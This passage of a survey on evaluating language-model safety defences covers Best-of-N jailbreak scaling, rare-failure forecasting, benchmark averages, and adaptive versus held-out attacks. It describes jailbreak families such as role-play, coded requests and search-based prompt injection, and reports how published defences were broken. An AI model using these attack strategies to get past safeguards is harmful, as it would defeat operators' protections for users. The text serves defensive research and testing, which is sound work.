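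In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law. In his statistical model, the logarithm of a goal's success probability roughly follows a bell curve, so there are fewer nearly impossible goals than a power law requires. The exponent then rises slowly as attempts accumulate, and a power law fitted to a small budget will underestimate success with a larger one. This would fit the direction of the errors in the 2024 forecasts. His model has five parameters, and he used it to extrapolate from at most 100 altered versions of each request to 10,000. The evidence comes from five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, he added noise to the language model's internal representation of the request, which users of a commercial chatbot cannot do.

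Other researchers had reported that the power law changes to exponential growth at large budgets. Biroli attributes this to the finite number of test requests. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once that is practically the only one left, the average follows that request's exponential curve.

He also separates two kinds of attempt that testers often count together. An attacker can send 100 altered versions and read one reply to each, or send one version and read 100 replies. If some versions work much better than others, trying 100 versions gives a better chance of success than repeating one, by Jensen's inequality. Testers who report success within 100 attempts should state which kind they counted.

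### Forecasting rare failures among many users

A large operator faces repeated attempts even if no user tries twice. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked how to use a test of a few hundred queries to predict failures among tens of thousands. They start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refused in the test may still have an elicitation probability of one in 1,000.

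They forecast three quantities for $n$ queries with elicitation probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$:

| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | $\max_i p_i$ |
| Behaviour frequency | Share of queries with $p_i$ above a threshold $\tau$ |
| Aggregate risk | $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$ |

Aggregate risk can be high even when no query is dangerous by itself. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

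The method estimates $Q(n)$, the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and take the ten highest scores in the test. They then fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it. The assumption behind the line is that the top of the distribution resembles that of a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes to which extreme values tend under fairly general conditions. Extending the line gives

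$$-\ln Q(n)=c\,n^{-d},$$

where $c$ and $d$ come from the fit. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.1%. The left-hand side falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a quarter less for a tenfold increase in $n$. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.9, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 2%.

This formula resembles the Best-of-N law, but worst-query risk depends on the few most effective queries, whereas Best-of-N success at large budgets is limited by the goals that attempts rarely achieve.

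To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been badly wrong. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores and not just the top ten, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

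Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other wording of the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated harmful information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

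The method is of little use against an inventive attacker. It assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, but Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model. A forecast from 1,000 ordinary attempts cannot account for a new kind of jailbreak. The forecast also relies on only ten queries, so it is sensitive to which ones were sampled. The method is better suited to estimating how often a known kind of misuse will succeed as traffic grows.

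### The Resilience Gap

Another widely used average measures how much attacks add to the failures that a system already shows on plain requests. The Resilience Gap is

$$\text{RG}=\text{safe}_{\text{plain}}-\text{safe}_{\text{attack}},$$

the share of safe replies to plain requests minus the share of safe replies when an attack rewrites the same requests. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* gave the first results, from an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Across 39 text models, safety scores fell by an average of 19.81 percentage points under attack, and 35 of the models received a lower grade.

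*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gap for the version released a year later. The researchers tested eight openly available models on 264 requests, 24 from each of 11 categories, and counted results from 11 single-message attacks. Under attack, the unsafe share rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. The smaller gap doesn't show that models became safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. The 11.08% is also not a typical failure rate on harmful requests, because the researchers had picked requests that most models refused but at least two of 12 had answered unsafely.

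The overall gap hides large differences between categories:

| Category | Gap (points) | Unsafe when attacked (%) | Unsafe when asked plainly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 16.67 | 1.56 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 17.85 | 3.65 |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 20.45 | 8.85 |
| Hate | 4.08 | 21.79 | 17.71 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 16.05 | 14.06 |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 17.67 | 20.31 |
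| All 11 categories | 7.57 | 18.65 | 11.08 |

The two categories that looked safest on plain requests had the largest gaps. When models refuse nearly every plain request, the unsafe share has more room to rise, so a large gap does not by itself mean that a category is especially weak under attack. Intellectual property had the highest unsafe share under attack, at 22.66%, but its gap was only 8.60 points. The figures for plain requests are also sensitive to a few replies. With 24 requests and eight models, the 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe replies out of 192.

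Averaging over models hides just as much variation. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues could not tell whether these models recognised the attacks, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or gave disguised answers that the judge missed. The judge is a particular worry because it wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe replies in a calibration sample. Its error rate must have been lower on at least part of the benchmark, because otherwise the measured unsafe shares would all have been above 37.9%.

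A negative gap is possible only because the benchmark averages over attacks. Role-play attacks produced unsafe replies 35.7% of the time and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format 32.8%, while the rate for several other kinds was between 12.0% and 14.9%. A real attacker would not spread their efforts evenly over them, and could always use the plain request instead. If the tester counted the plain request as one of the attacks and took the most successful one for each goal, the gap could never be negative and would better estimate what a competent attacker can add.

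Averages over languages and conversation lengths can mislead in the same way. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) analysed 1.9 million replies from 61 model configurations in ten languages, using a statistical model that separates a system's general robustness from the difficulty of each request. It found that 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English, although people generally expect safety training to be weakest in languages with little training data. Cisco (2026) compared success rates for single messages and longer conversations. The differences ranged from −34.74 points for one model to 55.25 for another, so no constant correction could convert the single-message rate into the rate for longer conversations.

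### What averages are good for

An operator who wants to estimate its losses needs an average. If users make $m_i$ single attempts at goal $i$ and each success costs $h_i$, the expected loss is

$$\sum_i m_i\,h_i\,p_i.$$

When all goals are equally popular and equally costly, this is proportional to the one-shot rate. Suppose the 100 goals at the start of this section are types of fraudulent transfer from a bank. If 10,000 opportunists each try one at random, and each success costs £500, the bank should expect to lose £100,000 with either system. The worst goal doesn't change that total unless users find out about it.

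Now suppose instead that 100 determined fraudsters each have a randomly chosen goal and 100 attempts. About 87 of them succeed against system A and about two against system B, so B is far better. But if somebody publishes a list of B's weak goals and the fraudsters are willing to switch to those, all 100 succeed on their first attempt. The bank's choice depends on how persistent its attackers are, how much they talk to each other and whether it can fix B's two weaknesses before they share them. Averages were also misleading in the bargaining experiment, where two bots performed very differently against an ordinary opponent but were almost equally weak against the strongest attacker.

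The average is also less affected by chance than the result for the worst category. Suppose a tester tries ten goals in each of 20 categories, and attacks succeed 10% of the time in every category. The measured average will usually be close to 10%, but the highest measured rate for any category will average about 30%, simply because it is the highest of 20 small samples. A tester who wants to report a worst category should therefore identify it in one set of results and measure it again with new goals. A single confirmed success on a catastrophic goal does not need this second measurement, because even in a small sample it proves that the failure can happen.

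For someone choosing between many models for ordinary use, steadiness may matter more than a precise account of the worst case. The Artificial Analysis index is meant to help with such choices and is built from averages, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to give a model access to a bank's payment system.

| Decision | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Budgeting for losses from casual misuse | One-shot rate, weighted by how often users pursue each goal and what it costs |
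| Setting a limit on retries or the point at which to ban an account | Success within $K$ attempts, for the number of attempts the limit allows |
| Deciding whether to offer a dangerous function at all | Rate on the worst goal or category, with the best available attack and realistic retries |
| Choosing which defence to repair next | Rates for each category and attack, compared with plain requests |
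| Planning for a large increase in traffic | Forecast of aggregate risk and worst-query risk |
| Showing that a new attack is an improvement | Success within the same number of attempts as its rivals, including repeated plain requests |

Testers can calculate most of these from one experiment if they record the goal, attack and outcome of every attempt. If a goal has $c$ successes in $m$ independent attempts, an unbiased estimate of the chance of succeeding within $K\le m$ attempts is

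$$1-\binom{m-c}{K}\Big/\binom{m}{K}.$$

If two of 100 attempts succeed, the estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 19%. Researchers who keep only the final percentage cannot calculate this estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the records from earlier studies were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

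## Fixed attack sets and attackers who adapt to the defence

The Best-of-N program makes the same kinds of random change to a request whatever defence it faces, and it doesn't adjust them after a refusal. A person who faces a new filter will try to work out what it catches and how to get around it. Tests of defences vary in how much they let the attacker adapt in this way.

A fixed attack set is a list of attacks written beforehand, often for older models, that the tester replays unchanged. A generic automated attack, such as GCG or PAIR, searches for effective messages against the defended system itself, but the tester uses an existing search procedure without adapting it to the defence. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises according to how the particular defence works or responds. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) sets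 a stricter standard for attacks on image classifiers. Under this standard, the attacker builds the attack after the developers have completely specified the defence, exploits knowledge of that defence, and is limited only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, an adaptive attack must account for the new version.

It matters who moves last. Suppose a developer can block either role-play or coded requests, but not both. If the test set contains only role-play, the developer blocks role-play and reports a success rate of 0%. A user who finds that role-play fails can switch to code and succeed every time. In general, if $\alpha(\tau,A)$ is the probability that attack $\tau$ succeeds against defence $A$, then

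$$\max_{\tau}\min_{A}\,\alpha(\tau,A)\ \le\ \min_{A}\max_{\tau}\,\alpha(\tau,A).$$

On the left-hand side, the attacker commits to an attack and the developer picks the best defence against it, whereas on the right-hand side the developer commits first. In the example, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is 1. Testing on a fixed set resembles the left-hand side, because developers can study the attacks while they build the defence. Deployment resembles the right-hand side, because the operator must release the system before users can attack it.

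A low attack success rate on a fixed set is evidence of robustness only against users who never change their approach, but malicious users adapt. The defence may still be good, but the test doesn't prove it. A high success rate on the same set would prove that the defence has a weakness, since even one working attack is enough to show that.

### How image-classifier defences failed

Research on image classifiers showed that a defence can stop the usual attacks yet fail against attacks adapted to it. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. All nine were presented as secure against white-box attackers, but none had a mathematical guarantee. The usual attacks follow the classifier's gradients. Seven of the defences made those gradients useless as a guide, but images that could fool the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues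 worked around this, for example by replacing the part of the defence that spoiled the gradient with a smooth approximation. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

One of these defences randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one, which would cover more of the possible random changes, as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero with an attack that averaged over the random changes.

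Another defence recoded the pixel values and added adversarial training. Its reported accuracy under attack was 80%, but a better attack reduced this to 30%. With adversarial training alone, the classifier was 47% accurate under attack, so the recoding had made the classifier less robust. The developers had trained the classifier against an attack that the recoding weakened, and it had learned to resist only that attack.

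Almost no developers tested their defences adaptively in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of each substantially below the published figure, even though almost all of the thirteen papers had included an adaptive test. Often, the developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

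The successful attacks were simpler than the developers' own attacks and used only well-known tools. But no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so their results don't give a failure rate for defences in general. They did report on every defence they had originally selected, including those that turned out to fail in similar ways.

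### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers working on language models then forgot these lessons. Most developers tested their defences by replaying fixed sets of known jailbreaks or by running generic attacks with little compute. To show how much this matters, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences from four families.

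| Family | How it works | Against malicious users | Against prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions or markers to what the model reads | RPO | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | StruQ, MetaSecAlign |
| Filtering | Has a separate model flag suspicious text | | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
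| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that planted instructions should disturb | | Data Sentinel, MELON |

Only RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop malicious users, so the results for the other ten are better evidence about testing methods than about jailbreaks.

All the attacks repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes candidate messages, scores each by how close it came to succeeding, selects the most promising, and updates either the candidates or its own strategy before the next round. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. The first attack used gradients. In the second, a language model proposed messages and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on the messages' scores. In the third, a search attack, a language model rewrote the best earlier attempts. In the fourth, the attackers were more than 500 people who entered a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000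 in prizes, and who could watch the system's steps as it worked.

This partly automates what Tramèr and colleagues thought impossible, since the retrained attacker received the description of each defence from the paper that proposed it. People still had to choose an attack for each defence and write a suitable scoring rule. They also checked the successes by hand, because an attacker can learn to score well without beating the defence. In the test of StruQ, for instance, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which was little evidence of a weakness in the defence.

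On HarmBench requests, the retrained attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. The gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against RPO. Among the prompt-injection defences, fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, and the search attack raised this to 96%. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. Most of the original papers on the twelve defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

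People broke every challenge in the contest, including the 29 tasks on which the search attack managed only 69%.

These before-and-after pairs don't show how the system performs with no defence. The next table adds that result for two models working as assistants that read emails, calendars and web pages. The fixed attack is a single standard template, and the adaptive attack is the search. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini system completed.

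| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks done (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
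| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who used it to test a defence on that model could have reported a perfect score even if the defence did nothing. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time against the same undefended model.

PIGuard was the most robust defence on Gemini, at 71%, but the system completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it, apparently because its filter blocked much of the harmless text that the assistant needed to read. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting did slightly better than PIGuard, although it made almost no difference on Gemini.

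Ranking the defences by these figures would be a mistake. Nasr and colleagues warn that the results are not necessarily comparable across defences. They mostly followed each defence's original test set-up, so the tasks and attacks differ. The Protect AI row also leaves out some tasks that the filter made impossible for any attacker.

The search could often defeat MELON without being told how the defence worked, though knowing the design helped. Against a Llama model with this defence, it succeeded 76% of the time when it learned only from the system's responses, and 95% of the time when it had full knowledge of the design.

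### How later defence papers test themselves

Several defence papers from 2026 report how their own proposals performed against adaptive attackers, including unfavourable results. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) evaluates defences that need no further training of the model. The self-reminder adds a note telling the model to decline harmful requests. Spotlighting, designed to counter prompt injection, marks the user's whole message as data. The paper's proposed layered defence combines the two and then has the same model review its reply before the user sees it.

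They first sent each of 300 HarmBench requests once. Then, using a method modelled on PAIR, they had another small language model make up to ten attempts at each goal, reading the reply after each one.

| Defence | Qwen 2.5 7B, fixed | Qwen 2.5 7B, ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed | Llama 3.1 8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
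| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, the fixed test showed no clear difference between the self-reminder and Spotlighting, and an operator might reasonably have picked Spotlighting for its slightly lower rate. With ten attempts, the attacker beat Spotlighting almost twice as often as it beat the self-reminder. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker can argue a model out of treating a message as data more easily than out of following a plain statement of its safety obligations.

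But most of the increase on Qwen came from making more attempts rather than from adaptation. In a sample of 100 goals, the fixed requests achieved 11 against the layered defence. An attacker that made ten attempts without seeing the replies achieved 41, and one that read the replies achieved 48. The difference between 41 and 48 was too small to distinguish from chance. These results fit the earlier arithmetic, in which a one-shot rate of 9.7% could become anything from 9.7% to 64% after ten independent attempts. A comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks should therefore give both the same number of attempts or report how much repetition alone achieves.

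Bayoumi and colleagues also took the attacks that had succeeded against a defended Qwen model and tried them on Llama with the same defence, where only 7% worked. Attacks that succeed against one system can therefore be a weak test of another, even when the attacks are new and the defence is identical.

Google DeepMind ran into a similar problem with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states and take far less compute to run than a second language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Which of two probe designs missed fewer harmful requests depended on the attacks used to test them. The selected probe missed 2.41% of harmful requests disguised with known jailbreaks, but 42.46% of harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories. Another design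 missed 42.28% of the requests disguised with known jailbreaks and 28.07% of the rewritten ones.

The rewriting model had no information about the probe's weaknesses and only one try per request. Kramár and colleagues first tried an attacker that received feedback over ten turns, but found that repeating its first turn ten times worked better. Their feedback loop was evidently poor, so the result is weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could learn from feedback. They state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, but Google has deployed such probes anyway.

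Developers can also run an adaptive test that is too weak. JBShield checks a model's internal states for signs that a request is both harmful and a jailbreak. Its developers attacked it with a modified version of GCG and reported a success rate of 0%. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, tailored GCG to the defence more carefully and succeeded 46.2% of the time on average over five settings, and 53.4% in the best one. They then proposed a replacement and attacked it with full knowledge of its design. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. The 7% also calls for some caution, because the people who built the defence again built the attack. It is still more informative than the 0%, because Derya and Sunar had just shown that they could break a defence of the same general kind.

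In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that judges groups of similar messages. It cut the success rates of two unmodified automated attacks from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%, but attacks adapted to the filter succeeded up to 100% of the time. They count PAIR, one of the two unmodified attacks, as non-adaptive, whereas Bayoumi and colleagues call their PAIR-style attacker adaptive because it revises its messages after each reply. A defence that has survived an "adaptive" attack may therefore not have faced an attacker who knew its design.

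Some researchers want the defence to adapt as well. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that two adaptive attacks defeated two static defences, and proposes a defence that learns from the attacks it encounters. By the standard that Athalye and colleagues set, a single test of such a system soon goes out of date, because each round of learning produces a new defence for attackers to study.

### Objections to demanding adaptive tests

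#### Real attackers have less computing power

Nasr and colleagues give the attacker ample computing resources, which most customers of a bank do not have. Athalye and colleagues, however, argue that slowing an attack down does not make a defence more robust, so a classifier that takes ten seconds to fool is as weak as one that takes one second. Their argument is convincing when the delay is a few seconds, but less so when a defence takes an attacker months to break.

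An ordinary fraudster would have the resources to run either attack. Where the search attack succeeded, it needed a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker took about four minutes per goal on a single consumer graphics card.

The objection is stronger against the two results on malicious users. For RPO and Circuit Breakers, the attacker's score depended partly on the probability the target model assigned to the forbidden text, which users can't see in an ordinary chat window. The researchers also ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each request while they retrained the attacker. The 98% and 100% results therefore show that the defences can be beaten, but they don't estimate how often customers would beat them. The 51.7% that Li and colleagues' human testers achieved against Circuit Breakers (tested under the name RR) is a more realistic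 figure for that defence.

#### Stopping crude attacks is worth something

Many malicious users copy a jailbreak from the internet and give up if it fails, so a defence that stops them reduces harm even if an expert can still get through. Nasr and colleagues accept this about filters, which they call useful but limited. Their contest also offers some support, since MELON cut the share of successful submissions on one version of Gemini from 11.1% to 0.4%, although people eventually beat it. Under the ten-attempt attack, Bayoumi and colleagues' layered defence still cut the success rate by 29 percentage points on Qwen and 36 on Llama.

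A fixed set can measure this benefit well if it resembles what crude attackers send. The bank could replay last month's attempted frauds against a new filter and learn how many it would have stopped. That result would support a claim about opportunists, but not a claim that the chatbot resists the prepared fraudster. The bank would also need to repeat the test as new jailbreaks spread.

The layered defence also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests that look harmful, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. These requests are deliberately tricky, so the refusal rate for ordinary customers would be lower. An operator may accept the extra refusals to stop determined attackers, but not to stop people who would soon have given up anyway.

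#### Tailored attacks make defences hard to compare

A fixed attack set gives every defence the same test. If each defence faced different attacks, a lower success rate might only mean that the attacks were weaker. Anyone can also repeat the test, so fixed sets remain useful for checking whether an update has reopened an old weakness.

Yet even a fair comparison can lead to the wrong choice of defence if it uses the wrong attacks, as with the self-reminder and Spotlighting on Llama. Using one automated attack for every defence helps, but that attack may work better against some defences than others. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied needed different attacks, so any single attack would have made some of them look strong.

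Testers can instead hold the attacker's resources constant and let the attacks differ. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which compares combinations of defences, assumes the same attacker capabilities throughout and gives each group of attacks the same number of queries. To allow tailoring, a tester could likewise give the attackers of each defence the same expert hours and computing budget, and equally detailed documentation. The comparison would still depend on the experts, who may know one kind of defence better than another, so it would be safer to have more than one team attack each defence.

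## Held-out attacks: testing on what the defender has not seen

A tester can withhold some attacks until the defence is finished so that its developers cannot tune it to the test. How informative this held-out test is depends on how much its attacks differ from the ones the developers had.

### Four levels of holding out

Suppose a bank's developers train a filter on role-play jailbreaks, in which the user asks the chatbot to act a part. A tester could hold out attacks at four levels:

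| What is new | Example | What a low success rate supports |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | A known role-play script with a different fraud in it | The filter does not depend on the particular request |
| The instance | A role-play script that the developers have not seen | The filter recognises role-play in general |
| The family | A request written in code | The filter can stop a kind of attack its developers did not have |
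| The attacker | People who had no part in writing the training attacks and who choose their own methods | The filter can stop what other people think of |

To test a defence on new attack families, researchers often leave out one family at a time. With four families, they train four versions of the defence, each on three families, and attack each version with the family it was not trained on. The figures below are invented.

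| Family | No filter | New goals | New instances | Whole family left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 60% | 2% | 5% | 21% |
| Coded requests | 50% | 1% | 3% | 48% |
| Appended strings | 40% | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| Gradual persuasion | 70% | 3% | 6% | 61% |
| Average | 55% | 1.5% | 4% | 35% |

A developer who tested only on new goals and new instances would report an attack success rate of 4% or less. The last column shows that a filter trained without coded requests stops almost none of them.

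The bank's deployed filter would be trained on all four families, so the last column describes four other filters built in the same way. The column is a useful forecast of what a fifth family might do if the fifth differs from the four about as much as they differ from one another. The forecast also depends on how the tester groups attacks into families. A tester who counts two similar codes as separate families can leave one out, train on the other and get a misleadingly good result.

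### How well defences generalise

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* tests defences on new goals. The researchers chose combinations of defences using two older models, then tried them on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with 200 HarmBench goals, only 13.5% of which overlapped with the earlier set. The recommended defences cut attack success by 85–100%. But the researchers used the same five attacks to choose the defences and to test them, so the result is weak evidence about how the defences would perform against a new attack.

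Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, studied how quickly an operator could react to a new jailbreak. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies, had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each for other harmful goals, and trained an input filter on the imitations. The filter cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% on new goals with the same strategies. It cut the rate by 93.6% on a second test set that altered the strategies, for example by using Morse code where the filter had seen other simple codes. The altered attacks therefore kept about 16 times as much of their original success as the unaltered ones. A simpler defence, a list of text patterns to block, also did well on the first set, but its performance fell more on the second.

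Every attack in the second set, which Peng and colleagues call "out-of-distribution", was a variant of a strategy that the filter had seen. The 93.6% result therefore applies to new instances of those strategies, not to entirely new strategies.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested detectors of malicious messages on whole collections left out of training. The detectors read a language model's internal states, and the data were about 105,000 messages from 18 public collections. The study scored them by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random malicious message as more suspicious than a random harmless one. The detector for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.996 when every collection appeared in both the training and the test data, but 0.912 when each collection in turn was left out of training. The share of pairs it ranked wrongly therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For three other models, the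 score fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

One possible reason is that a detector can learn to recognise the collection instead of the attack. Six of the collections contained only malicious messages and five only harmless ones, so a message's source often reveals whether it is malicious. A separate classifier identified the source correctly 96.6% of the time. But when Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular collections, the score changed by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that these features cause the gap.

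Holding out a collection of jailbreaks is not the same as holding out a family of attacks. The held-out collection may contain jailbreaks much like those in the others, which makes the test too easy, or it may have odd formatting, which makes the test hard for reasons unrelated to the attacks.

Some defences work well against attack families they were not trained on. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence against attacks that append a string to the request. The defence also cut the average success rate of hand-written jailbreaks from 38% to 4%, and that of PAIR from 17% to 6%. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports that its defence rejected an average of 96.4% of attacks when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.6% when also trained on two families of jailbreak. Training on plain requests may teach a model to recognise the forbidden goal however it is disguised. But an average can still hide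 one family that the defence handles poorly, as it does in the invented table.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports that its detector caught at least 99.9% of the attacks in each of four families when that family was left out of training, with no false alarms. All four families are attempts to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions, so they may be more alike than role-play and coded requests are.

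### Sending the defence back to human attackers

Two older studies at Facebook had people write the attacks. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a classifier that detected offensive comments on Wikipedia. They asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that the classifier would mark as safe, retrained it on those messages, and then had crowdworkers attack the new version. Workers could earn up to five points per round, with two tries for each point.

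| Round | Classifier under attack | Attackers' average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 4.56 |
| 2 | Retrained once | 2.56 |
| 3 | Retrained twice | 1.60 |
| 4 | Retrained three times | 2.89 |

In the fourth round, the workers had to continue a conversation instead of writing a standalone message. A remark that is harmless by itself can be cruel as a reply, and the classifier had learned to judge only single messages. The new kind of attack undid part of the progress of the first three rounds.

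Dinan and colleagues also trained a classifier on an equal number of offensive messages from workers who weren't trying to fool a classifier. On a scale from 0 to 100, it scored 88.0 on new messages of that kind but 13.7 on the third-round attacks. The classifier trained on all three rounds scored 83.7 on the ordinary messages and 59.9 on the attacks. If both had been tested only on new ordinary messages, the first classifier would have looked better, even though it was far easier to fool.

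Attacks collected against one system are not a fair test for comparing it with others. Every third-round attack had already fooled the twice-retrained classifier, so it scored 0 on them. The once-retrained classifier scored 32.1, although it had done worse than the twice-retrained one on the first-round attacks.

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) reduced this problem by collecting attacks on several chatbots. In 14-turn conversations, crowdworkers tried to goad a bot into saying something offensive. The researchers set aside 180 of these conversations for testing. Without a filter, their main chatbot gave acceptable replies 55% of the time. A filter trained on older data raised this to 87.2%, and one also trained on the new conversations raised it to 94.4%.

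In this test, the improved chatbot replied to recorded conversations from the same project as the training data rather than to new attacks, so the 94.4% may not hold against new attackers, or even the same ones after more practice. Xu and colleagues found that the odds of an offensive reply rose by about 15% with each further utterance in a conversation, and by about 4% with each conversation a worker had already completed.

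### Why a test needs both held-out and adaptive attacks

A held-out attack is new to the defender, but nobody need have chosen it for its effect on this defence. An adaptive attacker looks for whatever works, whether or not the developers have seen it before. If $\alpha(\tau,A)$ is again the probability that attack $\tau$ succeeds against defence $A$, a held-out test estimates

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim Q}\,[\alpha(\tau,A)],$$

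where $Q$ describes the unseen attacks that the tester draws from. An adaptive attacker tries to reach

$$\max_{\tau\in T}\alpha(\tau,A),$$

where $T$ contains every attack that the threat model allows. The average measures generalisation, and the maximum measures how bad the worst remaining weakness is. One attack can be both held-out and adaptive, like the newcomer that researchers trained against the finished Go program.

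*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) ran both kinds of test on two ways of training a model to ignore an attack. BCT trains the model to write the same response to an attacked message as to a clean one, while ACT trains its internal states to match on the two messages just before it responds. The adaptive attacker was a language model that the researchers trained separately against each defended system.

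On GPT-OSS-20B, held-out prompt injections succeeded 4.4% of the time against BCT and 29.6% against ACT. Adaptive attacks reversed the order, succeeding 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT. The two tests used different tasks, which may explain some of the change. The Gemma-4-E4B results are a clearer reason not to rely on held-out tests alone, because both defences reduced the success of held-out attacks to nearly zero but neither withstood the adaptive attacker.

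Testers need held-out attacks as well as adaptive ones. An adaptive attack can fail because its search method is poor, as Google DeepMind's feedback loop did, and a varied set of held-out attacks may expose a weakness that one search method would never reach. The developers may also have trained against the same attacker that the tester uses, as happened with the negotiation bot. And the bank needs some estimate of how its filter will cope with the next jailbreak that customers copy from the internet, which nobody will have tailored to that filter.

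In a sound protocol, evaluators freeze the defence, run the held-out attacks once, and then give adaptive attackers access to the same version. If the developers change the defence in response to the results, they need new held-out attacks and another adaptive test.

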